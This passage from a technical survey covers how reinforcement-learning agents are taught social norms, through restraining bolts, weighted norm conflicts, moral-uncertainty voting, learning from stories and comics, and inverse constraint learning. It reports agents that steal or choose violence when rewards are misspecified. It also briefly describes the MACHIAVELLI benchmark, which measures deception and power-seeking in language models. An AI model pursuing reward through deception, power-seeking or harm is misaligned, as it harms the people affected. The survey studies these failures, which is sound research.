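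The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. For a small grid, computing the two penalties took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the hull grows exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

### The car that never leaves the garage

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) object to strict rankings themselves. A driverless car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none.

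They replace the strict ranking with a metric for judging trained policies:

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \left(1 - \frac{\text{average violations of norm } i}{\text{most possible violations of norm } i}\right)$$

The number $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. When the base $b$ is 1, the score and all the norms count equally. As $b$ grows, the metric approaches a strict ranking.

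For the car, suppose a completed trip earns the full score and avoiding collisions is the only norm, with rank 1. Driving then beats staying in the garage whenever the risk of a collision is below $1/b$. With $b = 10$, the value the researchers used in their experiments, the car would drive even if one trip in eleven ended in a crash. For a real car, someone would have to choose $b$ as carefully as a regulator sets an acceptable accident rate, though 10 may be fine for a video game.

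The researchers run 100 trials to search for penalties that score well on the metric. In each trial, an optimisation program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm, trains five agents with those penalties, scores their behaviour and uses the result to pick the next penalties. The longest training runs take about five hours on one core, so a search can use about 2,500 core-hours. In the merchant's forest, the search found different penalties from the 2025 method, but they produced the same behaviour. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best penalties, and because the agents still learn from a weighted sum, it can't find a policy like the moderate one in the delivery example.

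### Eat a ghost early, eat no ghosts

The main tests use Pac-Man in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts, where the highest possible score is 1,795. The vegan norm again forbids eating any ghost, while the vegetarian norm here permits eating blue ones. The "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. When the hungry and vegan norms both apply, the hungry norm ranks higher, so Pac-Man should ideally eat one ghost early and none after that.

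The researchers trained agents with two common deep-learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The figures below are averages over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Score | Hungry violations per game | Violations of the ban on eating ghosts per game |
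|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 85.2% | 1,498 | 0.73 | 3.64 |
| Vegan | DQN | 93.1% | 869 | – | 0.009 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 89.9% | 1,214 | – | 0.053 |
| Hungry | PPO | 83.2% | 1,441 | 0.056 | – |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | 0.036 | 1.03 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 18.1% | 44 | 0.41 | 0.093 |

PPO came close to the ideal in the conflict, missing the deadline in about 4% of games and eating more than one ghost in 5.6%. When the researchers added a contrary-to-duty obligation to lose a turn after eating a ghost, PPO almost always obeyed that too.

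DQN failed badly on the same conflict and rarely won. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of games and missed the deadline in 41%. In the remaining games, at least half of the total, it avoided breaking the deadline norm only because its score never reached 100, so the deadline never arrived.

Permission to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict, because eating one blue ghost satisfies the hungry norm without breaking the ban. DQN then won 89% of its games, but with the penalties from the search it still broke the hungry norm in 17% of them. Another set of penalties cut that to 8% and reduced violations of the ban by three quarters, so the search had missed a clearly better set. With the softer ranking in the same case, raising $b$ improved compliance with the hungry norm only slightly, while violations of the lower-ranked ban rose sharply.

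These agents received 83 prepared features of the game, such as the location of the nearest food. Learning from the screen image was harder. DQN learned the vegan norm from images, but it broke the vegetarian one about twice as often as before, because scared ghosts turn pale blue or pale orange, which are hard to tell apart. It obeyed the hungry norm about as well as before but won only 65% of its games. For the conflicting norms, training on images produced no good policies. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, while the penalty for missing the deadline comes long after Pac-Man should have eaten one. Even in these tests, the agents received the automata's states directly and didn't have to recognise violations from the image.

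The researchers compared their results with published figures for two planning methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL:

| Method | Vegan: games won, score, violations | Vegetarian: games won, score, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt with PPO | 89%, 839, 0.005 | 88%, 963, 0.024 |
| Restraining bolt with DQN | 93%, 869, 0.009 | 90%, 1,214, 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89%, 825, 0.06 | 88%, 1,139, 0.03 |
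| Policy fixes | 88%, 793, 0.19 | 74%, 900, 0.05 |

Restraining bolts are clearly better on the vegan norm. Results on the vegetarian norm are mixed: DQN scores higher than OFTEN-DEEPRL but commits more violations, while PPO scores lower but commits fewer. The agents with restraining bolts also had more training, but they need no model of the world, whereas both planning methods rely on a handwritten one. The planning methods also handle only norms that must hold at every step, so the comparison leaves out the hungry norm and does not test how the methods handle conflicts.

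### Suspending a norm for a while

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, have no separate task reward. Their simulated vacuum robot's job is one of its norms, and each norm has a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them come to injury | 40,000 |

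At every step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by 0.99 per step. Among the plans most likely to satisfy all its norms, the robot chooses one with a low total penalty. It can also use later events to revise its record of which norms it suspended.

In one test, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle dries up in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. In another test, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room may walk in with probability 0.125 at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for one step is 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up at once despite the damage to itself.

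Kasenberg and Scheutz then let the robot warn the person, who is on the phone. Interrupting the call carries an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 104 is below 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

This last answer depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200, and the robot would vacuum it up after all. Yet nobody would think of the discount factor as a moral judgement about glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. Their method also needs to know the transition probabilities, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Its advantage is that the robot records which norm it suspended, when, and with what penalty,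 so a person can check the reasoning.

### When people disagree about the norms themselves

All of these methods require someone to set the weights or ranks in advance. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent whose designers don't know which moral theory is right. Utilitarianism might favour a lie that saves a life, while a rule-based theory forbids it. Each theory has a credence, the probability that it is correct, and a score for every action in every state.

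Ecoffet and Lehman propose treating the decision as a vote in which each theory's influence depends only on its credence. Multiplying each theory's scores by its credence and adding them up would not achieve this, because the theories have no common unit. Rewriting one theory's scores in millionths of the original unit would make them a million times larger, so the sum would favor that theory's choice in every dispute, although nothing about the theory had changed.

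In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes per episode, which it can use for or against actions. The agent takes the action with the largest vote total, weighted by credence in each theory. Each theory learns the votes that best satisfy its own preferences, which leads to tactical voting. A theory that slightly prefers one action may put its whole budget on it, so a compromise that is every theory's second choice can never win. A theory also gains no extra influence when it has more at stake than usual. Training was often unstable.

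Variance voting prevents tactics by computing each theory's votes from its Q-values:

$$\text{vote for an action} = \text{credence} \times \frac{\text{Q-value of the action} - \text{average Q-value}}{\text{spread}}$$

The average covers the actions available in the current state, and the spread measures how widely the theory's Q-values typically vary across actions. The agent adds up the theories' votes and takes the action with the largest total. Dividing by the spread removes the units, so rescaling a theory's Q-values has no effect. Once the spreads stabilise, the total is a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents with both methods in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, and found that uncertainty could curb the extreme behaviour that results from following a single theory.

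Variance voting can still give odd results when the set of options changes. Suppose a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.6 scores lying at 10 and telling the truth at 8, and a rule-based theory with a credence of 0.4 scores them at 0 and 10. With only these two options, each theory's preference has the same size after scaling, so the higher credence wins and the agent lies. Suppose there is also a third option, which neither theory ranks first: the utilitarian theory scores it at −90 and the rule-based theory at 5. The utilitarian scores are now so spread out that scaling almost removes the gap between 10 and 8, and the agent tells the truth instead.

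Some flaw of this sort is unavoidable. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a deterministic voting system can avoid such reversals and still respect unanimous preferences only if one voter's preferences always prevail. A strict ranking of norms satisfies both conditions because the top norm decides every conflict.

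## What can an agent learn about norms from stories?

A designer can hardly write down manners and customs that nobody has spelled out. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, proposed that an agent could learn them from stories, which contain a culture's tacit values. In experiments, stories steered agents away from theft and violence. But the agents mostly learned to prefer what usually happens in a story, which is weaker than learning that something is forbidden.

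### Why stories?

Riedl (2016) argues in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that agents can learn a society's values from its stories. Every society has fiction that shows its values. Some stories teach them directly, like the tale of George Washington admitting that he chopped down a cherry tree. Stories meant to entertain help too, because their protagonists usually act on the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. A story can also reveal what a character is thinking, which an agent can't see when it watches someone demonstrate a task. People can also tell stories without any training.

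The main difficulty is that writers leave out what their readers already know. A news report of a bank robbery covers whatever made that robbery unusual, so a program could read thousands of reports without learning what all robberies have in common. Riedl addresses this by asking people for deliberately ordinary stories. Wu and Lin, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, doubt that stories contain enough detail to teach a skill such as driving.

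### From a story to a reward

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, turns stories into a reward function. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, describe the whole process:

1. Crowd workers each describe the same scenario in short, simple sentences.
2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards any sentence that fits no group.
3. From the order of events in the stories, it works out which events must come before others and which never occur together. This gives a plot graph.
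4. It matches the events to actions that the agent can take, and removes any event without a match from the stories that the graph allows.
5. It merges these stories into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one complete story.
6. The agent earns a reward for each action that takes it to the next event in the tree, and loses a point for any other action.

The agent's place in the tree becomes part of its state, as the automaton's state does in a restraining bolt. Without this memory, an agent rewarded for entering a building could go in and out forever to collect the reward again. Events that occur in more stories earn larger rewards. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes the agent as earning rewards for acting like the protagonist.

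### Buying medicine

The standard example is Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring medicine home, preferably a strong drug. The strong drug requires money and a prescription, while a weak one requires only money. To get a prescription, the agent must be examined at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal anything it needs. An agent rewarded only for coming home with medicine steals it, because stealing takes the fewest steps.

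In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) drew a plot graph by hand for this errand. The graph allows 213 stories, none of which contains a theft. Together, the stories form a tree with 827 nodes. The agent's base reward for reaching a new event is 10 points, multiplied by the share of stories that contain the event.

Suppose half of the stories include buying the strong drug, so that buying it earns 5 points. The agent must first ask the pharmacist for the drug, which loses a point because asking isn't an event in the tree. Buying therefore earns 4 points in total, while taking the drug without paying loses 1 and leaves the agent at the same place in the story.

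After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the clinic's examination failed, the agent tried the doctor's office after visiting the bank. If both failed, which happens about 6% of the time, it bought the weak drug.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl showed 83 people recordings of Quixote's agent alongside other agents and had them choose the more humanlike one. Against the agent that stole, Quixote's agent won 74 of 108 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 14. Against an agent modelled on three human players, it won 14 of 91, lost 42 and tied 35. The judgements were noisy, since 12 of 33 picked a winner in a condition where these two agents behaved identically. Harrison and colleagues think the human-based agent looked more natural because it finished getting a prescription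 before doing anything else. The raters judged how human the behaviour looked, which isn't quite the same as whether it was proper.

### Has the agent learned not to steal?

Harrison and colleagues then deleted one event at a time from the tree, to imitate a program that fails to match the event to any action. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent went back to stealing when the deleted event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drug or buying the weak drug. In the calculation above, buying the drug without its 5-point reward would lose the agent 2 points, while stealing it would lose only 1.

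A false match can be just as bad. Their matching program linked the event "buy strong drugs" to two actions, purchasing the drugs and picking them up. If both actions earn 5 points, buying the drugs yields 4 after a 1-point penalty for asking, while picking them up without paying yields 5, so the agent steals. Weighting each reward by the program's confidence in the match can fix this. With confidences of 0.9 for purchasing and 0.6 for picking up, the agent gets 3.5 points for buying and 3 for stealing. But if the second confidence rises to 0.8, stealing yields 4 points and the agent steals again.

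Quixote avoids theft only as long as the rewards for buying exceed the penalty for the extra steps, because nothing in it represents a ban on stealing. Riedl acknowledged this in a comment on *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, saying that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

The pharmacy test also used stories researchers had designed to be free of theft. Harrison and Riedl used crowdsourced stories in another test, but these were about robbing a bank. In 60 stories, crowd workers described how John the robber and Sally the teller would behave. An agent rewarded for John's escape with the money had him open the cash register himself and leave without speaking to anyone. With Quixote's rewards, and with story events matched to actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery from the stories.

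Automatic matching worked less well. Harrison and Riedl set a threshold for how similar an event and an action had to be:

| Similarity threshold | Plots left after matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | A consistent robbery in which the police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | Close to the robbery with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | John shows Sally his gun again and again, because many events match that action |

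The robbery stories taught Quixote the usual way to commit a robbery. Quixote learns what people expect to happen in a scenario, which may or may not be good conduct, depending on the scenario and the storytellers. To learn right from wrong, an agent also needs to know which characters it should not imitate.

### Goofus and Gallant

*Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, shows two boys in the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every panel is already labeled as proper or improper behavior. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of the sentences to tell which boy was acting.

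The best model, a version of the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly. Twenty people scored 81.8% on the same task, so the model may have learned some patterns specific to the comic as well as some norms. Its usefulness to an agent depends on how well it judges behaviour outside the comic.

Frazier and colleagues tested this on events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and on science fiction summaries. Crowd workers labelled these texts. The last column below shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, calculated from the models' precision and recall.

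| Text | Trained only on the comics | With extra training on similar text | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 90.8% | – | about 51% |
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

On *Plotto*, the classifier was no more accurate than a program that ignored the text. It had learned something, because it found just over half of the events with the rarer label, but about half of the events it gave that label were mislabeled. The science fiction result is better, but it comes from a different language model, XLNet. The BERT version, which did best on the comics, scored only 65.0% on science fiction.

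These tests were also easier than real life, because Frazier and colleagues kept only events on which the crowd workers largely agreed. They removed 345 of 900 events from *Plotto* and 355 of 800 from the science fiction.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, released the sentences with 819 of the drawings. With more training data, BERT reached 94% on the text. A program that detects positive and negative feeling got only 62%, so BERT was recognising more than a cheerful tone. The release also labels each illustrated example with the principles behind it, such as being responsible. Crowd workers agreed only moderately on these principles, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o choose two for each example. In a sample of 100, human reviewers accepted at least one in 93% of cases and both in 61%.

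Al Nahian and colleagues describe the corpus as small and its division into good and bad behaviour as coarse. In one sentence, a boy apologises to his father for breaking a camera. Breaking the camera was wrong and apologising was right, but the sentence gets a single label.

### A normative prior for text games

A classifier like this can serve as a normative prior, a model trained beforehand to judge described behaviour and then used to bias an agent. Designers don't have to supply stories or demonstrations for each new task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in three small text games, where the agent picks from a list of actions.

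In Playground World, the agent collects its sports gear, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. It can also help its teammates or make fun of them, but neither affects the task. In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. Beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking for information and persuading the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns points for finding and stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps a customer or a colleague, one form is no longer worth any points.

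The wording of an action can change how acceptable it sounds, so the researchers had crowd workers write three descriptions of each action. The game picks one at random and the classifier returns two scores for it, $L_{norm}$ for acceptable and $L_{\neg norm}$ for unacceptable. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using them. GG-pos multiplies the task reward by the score for acceptable behaviour:

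$$R = R_{task} \times L_{norm}$$

GG-mix multiplies it by the difference between the scores, which is negative when the classifier disapproves:

$$R = R_{task} \times (L_{norm} - L_{\neg norm})$$

GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and uses policy shaping, which adjusts the agent's preferences among actions directly. The agent's network gives each available action $a$ a score $L_a$, and the higher the score, the more likely the agent is to choose that action. GG-shaped changes the score to

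$$L'_a = L_a \times (L_{norm} - L_{\neg norm})$$

Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world and compared it with an agent that had only the task reward and no classifier. In the playground and superhero games, every agent reached the maximum task score. The agent without the classifier took the violent route through Superhero World. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one, and GG-shaped took peaceful actions more than half the time.

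In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly helped anyone. GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score observed. The researchers conclude that policy shaping works best when good conduct lowers the task score.

### Does the classifier deserve the credit?

The classifier's own scores give reason for doubt. These are its average confidences across the descriptions of some of the actions:

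| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Aid someone | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Taking money can be innocent, depending on whose money it is, but the classifier sees only one sentence and can't check. That limitation doesn't explain why it didn't rate making fun of others as unacceptable. Of the 36 actions that Al Nahian and colleagues list, it rated only five as more unacceptable than acceptable on average: beating the informant and going north, south, east and west.

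The wording of the action descriptions also affected GG-mix's behaviour in Superhero World. The researchers trained it with one of three sets of descriptions at a time, keeping the actions and their consequences the same. With two of the sets, it strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the third, it mixed peaceful and violent ones, because the classifier gave some descriptions the opposite of the correct label.

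GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the task reward by the classifier's score. Helping a customer in Clerk World earns no task reward, so neither method can reward the clerk for helping, however high the score. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms, but under these formulas there was none. Both methods can work in Superhero World because the agent earns task rewards for completing each part of the mission, and the classifier's score can raise or lower them.

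Policy shaping avoids this problem but can change an action's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent in the playground gives joining the meeting a score of −1 and making fun of a teammate a score of −2. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the agent joins the meeting 73% of the time. Now suppose a better classifier than this one returns a difference of +1 for joining and −1 for making fun. Policy shaping multiplies each score by its difference, so joining stays at −1, but making fun rises to +2 because both of its numbers are negative. The agent then makes fun of its teammate 95% of the time.

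Adding 3 to both original scores, to make them 2 and 1, would leave the agent's original probabilities unchanged. After shaping, however, the scores would be 2 and −1, and the agent would make fun of its teammate only 5% of the time. The classifier's effect thus depends on a quantity that doesn't affect the agent's own preferences. Adding a multiple of the classifier's difference to each score, instead of multiplying the score by it, would always push the agent in the right direction.

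Multiplication can also make an agent more random. Multiplying the scores by a difference between 0 and 1 shrinks them towards zero, which evens out the action probabilities. A more random agent will stamp fewer forms and help more customers by accident. Al Nahian and colleagues observe that GG-shaped lost task reward late in training without helping any more than before, so helping does not fully explain the 60% loss. A control agent with random scores in place of the classifier's would have shown how much of the helping was due to the comics.

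The way the paper measures good conduct is another reason to doubt the Playground World results. GG-pos and GG-shaped took normative actions about 40% of the time, but the paper defines a normative action as any available action that the task doesn't require and that doesn't make the task fail. Taken literally, this includes making fun of a teammate. The Superhero World results are more convincing because the researchers compared peaceful actions with violent ones.

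### Bigger games

Later tests used games that the researchers hadn't built for the purpose. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated 25 text adventure games to record which actions were morally good or bad. Such games often ignore morality in their scoring or reward players for theft and violence. The researchers gave an agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, and changed its Q-values as follows:

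$$Q'(s,a) = \begin{cases} Q(s,a) - \kappa & \text{if the model's immorality score for } a \text{ exceeds a threshold} \\ Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a fixed positive number. Subtraction makes a disapproved action less attractive, whatever the sign of its Q-value. With the conscience, the agent behaved less immorally and did about as well at the games.

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), is much larger. It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, and measures deception, the pursuit of power and other harms. Language models labelled the scenes and were more accurate than human annotators. The researchers found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, both in language models such as GPT-4 and in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Adding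 an artificial conscience or a prompt asking for moral behaviour could improve the balance between the two.

Both benchmarks date from a time when a game-playing agent needed a separate model to judge its actions. MACHIAVELLI already used language models as players, judges and annotators. Researchers have since turned to the norms of language models themselves, and some developers train these models on stories in which an AI behaves well.

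### Whose stories?

Riedl and Harrison wrote that stories are "necessarily reflections of the culture and society that they were produced ..." (quoted in Flood, 2016, *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests*). They meant this as an advantage, but stories also reflect a culture's prejudices. Frazier and colleagues used their own norms to filter their sources. They removed overtly racist or misogynistic events from *Plotto*, which cut the collection from 1,462 events to 900, and left out *Goofus & Gallant* strips from before 1995 because manners had changed.

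In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), the radio host suggested to Riedl that researchers were putting their own values into the robot. He answered that the values would come from "whomever we choose to tell the stories". The normative prior's stories come from a comic in an American children's magazine. The 2025 release presents this as an improvement on Delphi, whose training data came partly from online forums such as Reddit, because the comic's writers set out to teach good behaviour. A carefully edited source is less likely to contain abuse, but it gives only one publisher's view of how children should behave, and situations such as a bank robbery or a busy post office are well outside its subject.

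Al Nahian and colleagues accept that their norms are Western and not universal. They say that a normative prior is meant to describe what a particular group considers acceptable, and that the rest of the method doesn't depend on which group it is. Another society could train a classifier on its own stories and use that instead. This is a fair answer to the charge that they present American manners as ethics. But they admit that collections with clear labels are rare, and *Goofus & Gallant* is unusual in having a character whose every action is wrong. A second collection also wouldn't help an agent that serves people from both societies at once, since someone would still have to decide which classifier it should follow.

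## What can an agent learn about norms from the conduct of others?

An agent can also learn norms by watching people, so no one has to write stories. But a recording of behaviour shows only what people did, and a norm also covers what they would have refused to do. The agent therefore needs other information too, such as what the people wanted or whom they punished.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

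Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a demonstrator's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, use a common version in which the designer lists features $\phi_i$ of each step and the algorithm finds a weight for each one:

$$\hat R_w(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

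The algorithm starts with initial weights and computes the best policy under them. It then compares how much of each feature that policy collects with how much the demonstrators collected, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. It requires a complete model of the environment, except for the reward.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot watches couriers who earn 100 points per parcel and always drive around the closed park. Any penalty above about 25 points for entering the park explains their choice. Penalties of 26 and 26,000 fit the couriers' behaviour equally well, but a robot with the smaller penalty would cross the park for a more valuable parcel. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes all routes equally good.

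Noothigattu and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pac-Man, where they knew the true rewards. They first gave it 100 games played by an agent that had learned to maximise its score, and then 100 games played by an agent that avoided eating ghosts. The table shows the learned weights, rescaled so that their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the true weights.

| Event | True reward | Learned from score-maximising play | Learned from play that spares ghosts |
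|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Winning | 500 | 122 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 249 | −930 |
| Dying | −500 | −837 | −225 |

In the true rewards, the penalty for dying equals the reward for winning, while in the first set of learned weights it is almost seven times the reward. Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless found that the two lead to nearly equivalent policies. The last column shows that the algorithm detected the norm. This was much easier because "ghosts eaten" was one of only four features on the list. Without that feature, the algorithm could not have assigned the penalty to the right event.

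### Choosing between two policies at every step

Demonstrators who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at the task itself. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore trained one Pac-Man policy on rewards learned from games whose players avoided eating ghosts, and another on the ordinary game score. The first policy ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, where the maximum without eating a ghost is about 1,370. The second averaged 1,676 points.

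A third component, the orchestrator, decides which policy makes the next move. It is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which pays best in which circumstances. Here it sees only the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each move it receives

$$\lambda\,\big(r^C + \gamma V^C(s')\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\big(r^R + \gamma V^R(s')\big)$$

where $r^C$ is the learned reward for the move, $r^R$ is the game score, and the two $V$ terms estimate what each will add up to from the next state. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the importance of the norm.

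Pac-Man ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when it was 0.22 or above. Weighted sums often produce such jumps.

For moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator learned a pattern that a person can easily follow. It used the score-maximising policy until Pac-Man ate a power pellet, switched to the ghost-sparing policy while any ghost was scared, then switched back. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. A log of the switches shows which policy chose each move, but not why that policy chose it.

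Knoks and Slavkovik question whether the ghost-sparing policy should be called "ethical". Its learned rewards also favour eating dots and winning, because the demonstrators were playing the game as well as following the norm. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a more ambitious orchestrator that would select among or blend three policies: one learned from others' conduct, one that maximises overall welfare and one bound by explicit rules.

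### When does a missing act point to a ban?

In the recordings, the couriers never enter the park, drive around the same roundabout twice or cross the river where it has no bridge. A rule forbids the first, the second is pointless and the third is impossible, but frequency alone doesn't distinguish them.

The fact that people don't do something is evidence of a prohibition only if they would otherwise have wanted to do it. Suppose a robot initially assigns a 10% probability to a park being closed, and estimates that a courier would cross an open park 60% of the time and a closed one 5% of the time. Each courier it sees go around the park then multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and after five couriers the probability is 89%. But couriers would skip a second lap of a roundabout whether or not a rule forbade it, so the robot learns nothing about such a rule however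 many couriers it watches.

*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) builds on this idea. Its agents assume that others pursue their own interests, and treat behaviour that doesn't seem to benefit anyone as a sign of a norm. Alcaraz surveys related methods for detecting prohibitions that nobody enforces, including some that use past compliance to estimate how likely it is that a prohibition exists.

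Inverse constraint learning applies the idea to reinforcement learning. As *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains, it takes the expert's reward as known and looks for the constraint the expert was obeying. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraint, and then looks for a new guess that best separates this policy from the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

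$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\; J(\hat\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ measures how much policy $\pi$ enters the states that $c$ marks as forbidden. In the first round, the robot's policy crosses the park and the couriers don't, so the algorithm marks the park as forbidden.

A learned constraint may also cover more than the rule forbids. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that it includes all the states from which a violation has become unavoidable, as well as the violations themselves. For a courier on a heavy cargo bike, these include riding fast towards the park gate from a few metres away. A robot with better brakes could still stop in time, so if it learned the courier's constraint, it would treat a limit of the bike as part of the norm. Learned constraints therefore don't transfer easily between agents that move differently.

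### Rules that a person can read

A learned constraint is often a long list of forbidden states and actions. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) turns such lists into short logical rules. The system trains a deep Q-network and looks for actions that the network prefers but the experts never took. A second program generalises from these actions to a rule, and the system changes the network's reward to penalise breaking it. The process repeats, and a person can reject a rule or supply an informative example.

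In a traffic simulation, the system learned that an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction when the light is red. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a larger map with a pothole in the road, and the system learned a rule against driving into the pothole. Unbreakable rules would have left the car stuck there, but the system gives newer rules larger penalties, so the car briefly left the road to get past.

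The system learned a second prohibition that outweighs the one against leaving the road. It did not, strictly speaking, learn that a car may leave the road to avoid a pothole, so the detour still incurs a penalty. The ranking also depends on the order in which the system learned the rules, which may not match their importance.

The method also readily classifies acts that no expert performed as forbidden. If the network finds a better lawful route that no expert used, the system can wrongly classify it as a violation, so the human check is valuable. Deane and Ray describe this one case study and give no success rates, so it is unclear how often the system learns the right rules.

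### Treating ordinary behaviour as proper

Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, from *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses recordings of people with all sorts of goals, so it doesn't need to know what any of them wanted. The agent's extra reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_A(a|s) > P_H(a|s) \text{ and } P_H(a|s) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_A(a|s) < P_H(a|s) \text{ and } P_H(a|s) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

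$P_A$ and $P_H$ are the probabilities that the agent and a typical human would take the action. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two policies are in that state. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to 0 and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent receives a penalty for doing what people almost never do and a bonus for doing what they nearly always do. The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the sizes of the penalty and the bonus.

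Wu and Lin tested this in three small worlds:

- A robot crosses a room to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying, and the task reward ignores them all. With ethics shaping, the robot walked over fewer of the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones. It comforted more than the simulated humans did, because it could plan a route past several.
- A car must avoid other cars, and injured cats sometimes lie in its lane. It hit far fewer cats with shaping, and collided with other cars about as often as before.
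- A car can pick up elderly people with dementia who have wandered into traffic. It rescued more of them with shaping, and its task score fell slightly.

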